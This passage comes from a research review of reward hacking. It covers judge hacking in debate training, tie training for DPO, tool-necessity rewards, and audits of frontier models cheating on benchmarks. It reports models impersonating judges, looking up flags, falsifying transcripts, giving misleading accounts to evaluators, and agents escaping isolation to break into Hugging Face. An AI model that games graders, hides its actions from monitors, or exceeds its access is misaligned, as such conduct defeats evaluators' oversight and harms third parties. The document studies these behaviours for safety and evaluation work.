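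The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge itself solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon surpassed it. The problems resembled those of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, so the researchers had an answer key. They used the key to measure accuracy. They used it as the reward only in one extra RLVR run, which gives an approximate upper limit.

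| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but that gap is only 4.7 percentage points, so the gain is 2.1 points. The first figure pools three runs, the second pools four, and the third comes from a single run.

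With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. This matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks.

The generator in the baseline learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Nobody had planted this trick or told the critic to look for it, and the generator trained against a critic did not use it late in training. This is fairly good evidence that a critic can help with unforeseen shortcuts. However, the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the experiment does not test whether the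 benefit carries over to other kinds of tasks.

Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting the training set to a fifth of its size lowered the reward on new problems much more when the reward came from the answer key than when it came from the judge. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on most questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. This fits the earlier training experiments, in which the most damaging flaws were those a model could exploit the same way every time.

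The critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer critiques. They think a critic will hack the judge by default unless something restrains it. A prompt telling the critic to confirm correct solutions was not enough. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding loses the game. The word limit also has a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

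The designer needs a judge that can follow the dispute, but does not need to know the shortcut. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to under fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge, even though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It improved slowly, although a critic rewarded for classifying the solutions itself learned to do so reasonably well. Evidently, a critic that can classify solutions correctly may still struggle to persuade a weaker judge.

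Other debate experiments have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not train the debaters, and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the best of several attempts as a substitute for training that needs less compute. Selecting for the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop. Optimising the critic as well brought no statistically significant gain. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not train alongside the generator did no better than the baseline. Picking among a few attempts probably puts less pressure on the judge than a long training run.

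Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report the least encouraging result in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their generator became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Their model had nearly mastered the problems before training, and they had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, but it is unclear whether this explains the difference from the other results. All the training results here concern mathematics, where a short argument can settle whether an answer is right. On questions of judgement, a weak judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible critique from a sound one.

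### Ties that teach a model to ignore a feature

A designer who knows or suspects that some feature is irrelevant can build that into the training data. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one than it was under the starting model, without needing a separate reward model.

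Take a simple model that scores a response by its quality and its length, with weights $a$ and $b$. For a pair of responses, the winner's margin over the loser is

$$m = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s$$

where $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality and $\Delta s$ the difference in length. With DPO's scaling constant set to 1, training minimises $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Ideally $b$ would be zero.

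*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proved that $b$ generally ends up nonzero for models of this kind. If the winners are longer on average, the first training step raises $b$. Even if they are not, training can shift some of the weight that belongs on quality onto length when the two are correlated. Adding more pairs from the same source fixes neither problem. In an experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on test pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

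Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, and picks the "winner" of each at random. Say two responses are equally good but one is longer by one unit, so that $\Delta q = 0$ and $\Delta s = \pm 1$, and the model currently has $b = 2$. If the longer response gets the winning label, training pushes $b$ up with a strength of 0.12. If the shorter one gets it, training pushes $b$ down with a strength of 0.88, because the model was confidently wrong. The average over the two labels is a downward push of

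$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{b}{2}\right) \approx 0.38$$

At $b = 0$ the two pushes cancel, and if $b$ is negative the average push is upward. Ties therefore move $b$, the weight on length, to zero and keep it there. They do not change $a$, because the responses do not differ in quality.

Ordinary pairs still push $b$ away from zero, so a mixture shrinks the weight without eliminating it. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the weight that remains is at most

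$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda$ is the average squared difference in the spurious feature within those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is the same quantity for the ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties and $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda$, at most 32% of the weight remains.

The proofs cover only linear models whose margins stay small, so the researchers also tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The model had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and number of employees were correlated with the better hotel in the training data but had no effect on which hotel was better.

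| Training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, no correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Oddly, the last model did better when the correlation was reversed than when there was none. It may have learned a slight bias towards hotels that look worse, which would help only on the reversed test.

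### Features that nobody has named

The case for ties over group DRO is that ties might work on spurious features nobody has listed. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the method's inventors, argues that ties shrink the weight on any spurious feature that differs between the paired responses. A company could collect varied ties by letting annotators mark two responses as equally good, or by having a model change a response in many ways while keeping its quality. The argument follows from the linear theory, but the experiments do not test it on an unlisted feature, because the researchers built every spurious feature into the data themselves.

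The designer does need pairs that are really tied, and a biased annotator may not supply them. If annotators overrate long responses, they may call a pair equal when one response is a unit longer but half a unit worse in quality. With $a = 1$, training on that "tie" pushes the margin to zero at $b = 0.5$, which would preserve the length bias that the ties were meant to remove. Small differences in quality that do not depend on length are much less harmful, and the language-model experiment used near-ties rather than exact ones.

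Training on pairs in which the better response is also shorter would reduce the weight on length faster per example. But the designer must then identify the feature, and too many such pairs would make the model averse to length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) takes a middle course by labelling every tie in favour of the response with less of the style that tends to win in the ordinary pairs. It weights the ties so that their average style difference cancels that of the ordinary pairs at the start of training. This corrects the average difference but not leakage from a correlation between style and content.

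None of this has an established counterpart in RLVR. The paper that introduced ties lists extending the proofs to RLVR as future work, so ties can currently be used to repair models that learn from preferences, including reward models, but not to stop a coding agent from writing a lookup table.

### Choosing the ties that do the most

Some ties have almost no effect. In the example with $b = 2$, a tie whose responses differ in length by 0.1 pushes $b$ down with a strength of only 0.005, compared with 0.96 for a length difference of 2. *Selective Tie Learning* uses this difference in strength to choose ties under a limited budget. It trains a model on the ordinary pairs, measures that model's margin on every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. In these ties, the model most strongly prefers one of two equally good responses. The method then trains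 a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. One task was another version of the hotel problem. In the other, the safe response was always the better one, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them. Each tie in that task paired a response with a copy that had no diamonds. The table gives average accuracy over three random seeds.

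| Ties added | Hotels, no correlation | Hotels, reversed | Emojis, no correlation | Emojis, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 74.6% | 77.5% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.9% | 92.1% | 81.3% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 95.3% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored 30.5% on the reversed test. The selected ties raised accuracy on both the neutral and reversed tests, but not to a higher level on the reversed test than on the neutral one, so there is no sign that they merely reversed the shortcut. A selector that needed more computation, because it also estimated whether each tie would move the model in a useful direction, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, 500 selected ties raised accuracy on the reversed hotel test to 62.6%, compared with 27.2% for random ones.

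The improvement sometimes comes with lower accuracy where the old correlation still holds. Using all the ties lowered that accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on the emoji task, but did not lower it on the hotel task. Continuing to train a model that had already learned the shortcut, with ties added, worked better than starting again when there were few ties, but worse when there were many. With 100 selected hotel ties, continued training reached 67.3% on the reversed test, compared with 55.9% for a fresh start. With all 2,000, it reached 80.2%, compared with 95.3%. Regardless of how many ties were added, the continued models' average squared margin on new ties did not fall, which suggests that these models were still sensitive to the irrelevant details despite their improved accuracy.

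The method selects from an existing pool of ties and does not include a way to build one. In every experiment, the researchers made the pool by altering a spurious attribute they already knew. This approach suits a developer who has noticed that a model favours long answers and is about to retrain it. The experiments did not measure the effect on shortcuts other than the known one.

### Rewarding a tool call only when the task needs it

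An agent can also get the right answer while acting for the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They attached a meaningless cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a web index entry. Since factual questions usually require a search, the agent could learn to search whenever it saw the cue. To test this, they added the same cue to mathematics problems, where searching doesn't help. The table shows how often agents searched on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training.

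| Cue in training | Search rate without the cue | Search rate with the cue | With the cue, after training with the necessity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| "[REFERENCE]" tag | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| Request to put the answer in tags | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

The web index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but changed accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a verifier that checked final answers would hardly have noticed. Group DRO would need labels for the cue. Yang and colleagues instead had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. The reward became

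$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,k$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of unnecessary calls. A correct answer with one pointless search earns 0.5 and one without earns 1, so GRPO now favours the second. With two pointless searches, a correct answer earns no more than a wrong answer with none.

The reward removed nearly all the cue-driven searching, and accuracy on the GSM8K problems with the web index label rose to 92.8%. The same judge worked for all three cues, and its instructions did not mention them, so the designer did not have to know which feature the agent was relying on. However, the designer still had to anticipate that the shortcut would be an unnecessary tool call, and the judge had to be able to identify which tools a question requires.

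It is less clear when the shortcut forms. Attaching programming cues to the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable habit of running code on factual questions. During training, the agent improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly improved at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. Arunkumar and colleagues similarly suggest that a model must be competent enough to learn a hack. The cue's meaning also seems to matter, since a programming cue attached to the factual questions raised searching by at most 3.5 points. When the cue was a request to put answers in tags, the habit appeared if at least 80% of the cued training examples called for a search, and was largely absent at 70%.

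Each condition had one run of only 30 steps, which gave the agent little time to find ways to make a pointless call look necessary to the judge. After training with the reward, the agents almost never searched on mathematics problems, with or without the cue. Yang and colleagues report the reward's effects only on mathematics, so their results do not show whether the agents would still search when they needed to or had stopped searching altogether.

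## What has been observed in frontier models

Most of the training experiments used small models, and researchers had planted many of the shortcuts. Evaluators and AI companies have also searched the test runs of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, for shortcuts that nobody planted, which they usually call cheating. The cheating rates they report vary widely, even on the same benchmark. Audits of Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, have reported rates of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%.

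In a Cybench challenge, a model has to break into a vulnerable program or examine files to find a secret string called a flag. The verifier checks only whether the flag is right. The challenges come from past competitions, and many have solutions online, so a model with internet access can sometimes pass by looking up the flag.

### Why audits of one benchmark disagree

The 0.3% comes from Hamin and Edelman at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In December 2025, they published an audit of CAISI's past evaluations. An LLM-based tool searched the transcripts, and people checked the successful cheats it found. On Cybench, CAISI found three successful cheats by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by nine other models.

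*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, April 2026) found nearly four times as many cases on Cybench as earlier audits had. Its tool, Meerkat, groups similar transcripts and has an AI agent compare them, which helps when no single transcript looks suspicious.

The highest figure, 37.1%, comes from *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions: one that didn't mention cheating, one that banned looking up answers, and one with a stricter ban that threatened automatic failure. They audited all 1,518 transcripts, but the 37.1% applies only to the runs without a ban.

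| Audit | Cases counted | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes that resulted from cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | 16 passes that involved cheating | 464 passes | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no ban | 78 passes with any sign of cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, ban | 30 passes with any sign of cheating | 204 passes | 14.7% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, stricter ban | 11 passes with any sign of cheating | 185 passes | 5.9% |

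Part of the gap comes from different denominators. The 78 cases are 15.4% of all 506 runs without a ban, and this is the figure to compare with CAISI's 0.3%.

Differences in tools are a more likely explanation for CAISI's low cheating rate than instructions that suppressed cheating, which Kouremetis and colleagues suggest other evaluations may have had. CAISI's models had to reach the internet through a command line or Python, whereas Dreadnode's had a web search tool, and 161 of the 167 unbanned runs with cheating involved the web. Dreadnode's models were also mostly newer. Instructions cannot explain CAISI's low rate because, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its Cybench prompts had not told models that they couldn't look up flags or solutions online.

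Dreadnode and CAISI also defined a cheated pass differently. Dreadnode counted any pass where the model had searched for the challenge or competition by name, even if the search found nothing useful. CAISI counted only passes that resulted from cheating.

This matters for the claim by Kouremetis and colleagues that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. The fivefold case is GPT-5.4, which passed ten challenges without a ban, only two of them cleanly. With the ordinary ban, it passed eleven, nine of them cleanly. So it could apparently solve most of these challenges, and its score of ten was not far from its real ability. The totals for 21 of the models follow the same pattern (Grok 4.20 is left out because its run with the ordinary ban failed):

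| Instructions | Passes | Clean | With signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 205 | 130 | 75 |
| Ban | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Stricter ban | 181 | 173 | 8 |

The ordinary ban replaced 45 cheated passes with 44 clean ones. The stricter ban removed another 22 cheated passes, but the number of clean passes did not rise, so some of those 22 probably did depend on cheating. Chance also affected these counts, because each model attempted each challenge only once per set of instructions. Even when neither run involved cheating, 18.9% of results changed between two sets of instructions.

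Some models used other shortcuts when the instructions banned the obvious one. Web cheating occurred in 161 runs with no ban and 25 with the stricter ban, but the number of runs in which the model searched its own test environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs with the stricter ban, the model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how carefully the auditor reads the transcripts. Dreadnode's LLM judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. The researchers therefore added a program that searched for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

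The gap also appears on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports with faulty tests, CAISI found only two cases of a model looking up newer code that contained the fix, both by o3. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit of the related SWE-bench Pro that attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes to fixes the model had found in the project's version history. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a particular software flaw, 4.8% of runs passed by cheating. In one, GPT-4o flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding, the effect the verifier checked for.

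People can also supply the shortcut. Stein and colleagues found that the top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which ranks agents on command-line tasks, came with files that gave its agent correct answers. When they replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, its pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and it dropped from first place to 14th.

### What companies report about their own models

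AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the system cards or technical reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate cybersecurity skills, but none of the four reports auditing the results for cheating. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a Cybench pass rate near 100% and called the benchmark saturated. In Dreadnode's runs without a ban, that model passed 20 of 23 challenges, and five of those passes showed signs of cheating.

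The card for the next model, Opus 4.7, excludes cheated attempts from the software engineering scores but doesn't apply the same check to cybersecurity. Readers therefore usually have to rely on outside evaluators to know how much of a published cybersecurity score is genuine.

### Attempts, and what models say about them

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers five models on tasks that involve finding a flag. AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. An attempt is any action that breaks the task's rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. An LLM monitor read the actions and reasoning in every run. AISI measured how many known cases the monitor missed, and treats its rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds.

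*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures from 475 runs per model. Dreadnode tested three of the same models and also counted attempts.

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no ban | Dreadnode, ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% |
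| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – | – |

Both evaluators found the most cheating in GPT-5.4, but they disagree about whether GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 cheats more. Each of Dreadnode's figures comes from only 23 runs, so the disagreement may be due to chance. The differences among the three OpenAI models in AISI's column could easily be due to chance too.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model reported the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes be a real misunderstanding of the rules. Whether or not it is, asking the model is a poor way to find shortcuts.

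Reading the model's reasoning was not enough either, because models often wrote nothing about the cheating action. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the actions that AISI classified as cheating. A monitor can catch other cases, in which a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The most extreme attempt came on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation system by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. This failed, but AISI acknowledges that it might have worked on a less secure system.

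### Results from METR and Gray Swan

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, detected reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks but in over 30% on research engineering tasks, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. In 2026, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had previously evaluated, Forkast reports. AISI, by contrast, placed that model between its two OpenAI predecessors. Comparing two models' rates is of little use unless the same evaluator gave both models the same tasks.

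Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and tests every model in it on the same tasks. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which its agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal's news report and another by InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

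| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's broad definition covers both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cybench auditors would have no reason to count this kind of behaviour. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the scoring.

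A second benchmark, which Goodhart Labs is developing from tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, gives quite different rates for two of these models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan reports 4.1% for both.

### Agents that already had the answers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research,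 published their own assessment on the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out from public information how the benchmark generates its flags. They could therefore produce the right flag for any task before they attacked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, nevertheless described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions.

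OpenAI's verifier would have accepted those flags. However, the published description of ExploitGym mentions a second check on whether the agent obtained the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not include this check, but the agents reasoned as if it did. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

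The case was in effect an accidental test of a penalty, because the agents expected to fail if the scorer noticed how they had obtained the flag. They still did not return to honest work, probably because they could do little of it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. As in the coding experiments with penalties, an honest attempt cannot compete with a shortcut on a problem the model never solves. However, this was a single incident, driven mainly by one unusually persistent internal model that used a great deal of reasoning.

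The agents also tried to alter the evidence a monitor would use. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages, in which the recorded command was not the one that had run. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, and they showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning. Still, a monitor that reads transcripts is an outside verifier only if the model cannot edit them.

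The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. Some of the agents in the incident ran on that model.

### Less cheating or less catching

Gray Swan's low scores for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models could mean that developers have largely trained cheating out of them, but it isn't clear that rates are falling in general. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests. The review also describes mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI and Dreadnode found no clear relationship between capability and cheating,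 whereas CAISI's *Background* cites a study in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible coding tasks.

When the reported rate of cheating falls, the model may be cheating less or the auditor may be catching less of it. Ignoring false alarms, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the auditor's recall. If an auditor flags 2% of a model's runs, the model might be cheating in 2.5% of runs and the auditor catching 80% of those, or the model might be cheating in 10% and the auditor catching 20%.

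The first reading has some support. Gray Swan's benchmark records plenty of cheating by other models, so it can detect the kinds that those models use. OpenAI also reports that it accelerated its alignment training after the July incident. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* doubts that the company's first Astra model is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that OpenAI plausibly trained the two in similar ways, because it released them less than two months apart. If so, OpenAI would either have had to correct serious reward hacking with new techniques in a short time, or have already had such techniques and not used them on Sol.

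An observation by peralice supports the second reading. At first, peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, because the model's description of its solution sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described, and the difference was large enough to matter.

An intermediate possibility is that a model really does cheat less in tests but not elsewhere. Peralice used a planted opportunity to cheat that Fable 5.2 often exploited, and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well, much as Dreadnode's bans did, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But they are consistent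 with *Why do models task game* (August 2026), which found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight and the grader's ability.

One way evaluators could separate these explanations is to do a thorough second audit of runs that the first auditor did not flag. In the example with a reported rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 unflagged runs would contain about one missed cheat if the first auditor's recall is 80%, and about 16 if it is 20%. The second audit has to be much better than the first. Giving reviewers the intended solution helps, and CAISI found that this made its own tool more reliable.

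When loopholes are planted and their use is logged automatically, as in the work of Roth and colleagues, the count doesn't depend on an auditor's judgement, so a fall in the logged rate is a real fall in the use of that loophole. The fall may not extend to loopholes that look less like traps. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose flaws nobody had planted as a trap, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Evaluators would also need to compare the same model on tasks that look like tests and tasks that look like ordinary work.

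None of this shows how many shortcuts every auditor misses. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results, and states that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in them without being caught. It cannot be certain, because an unnoticed cheat is recorded as an ordinary pass. At OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI did not discover that complex cheating had been rising during training until it learned what to look for, improved its monitor and searched the old transcripts again.
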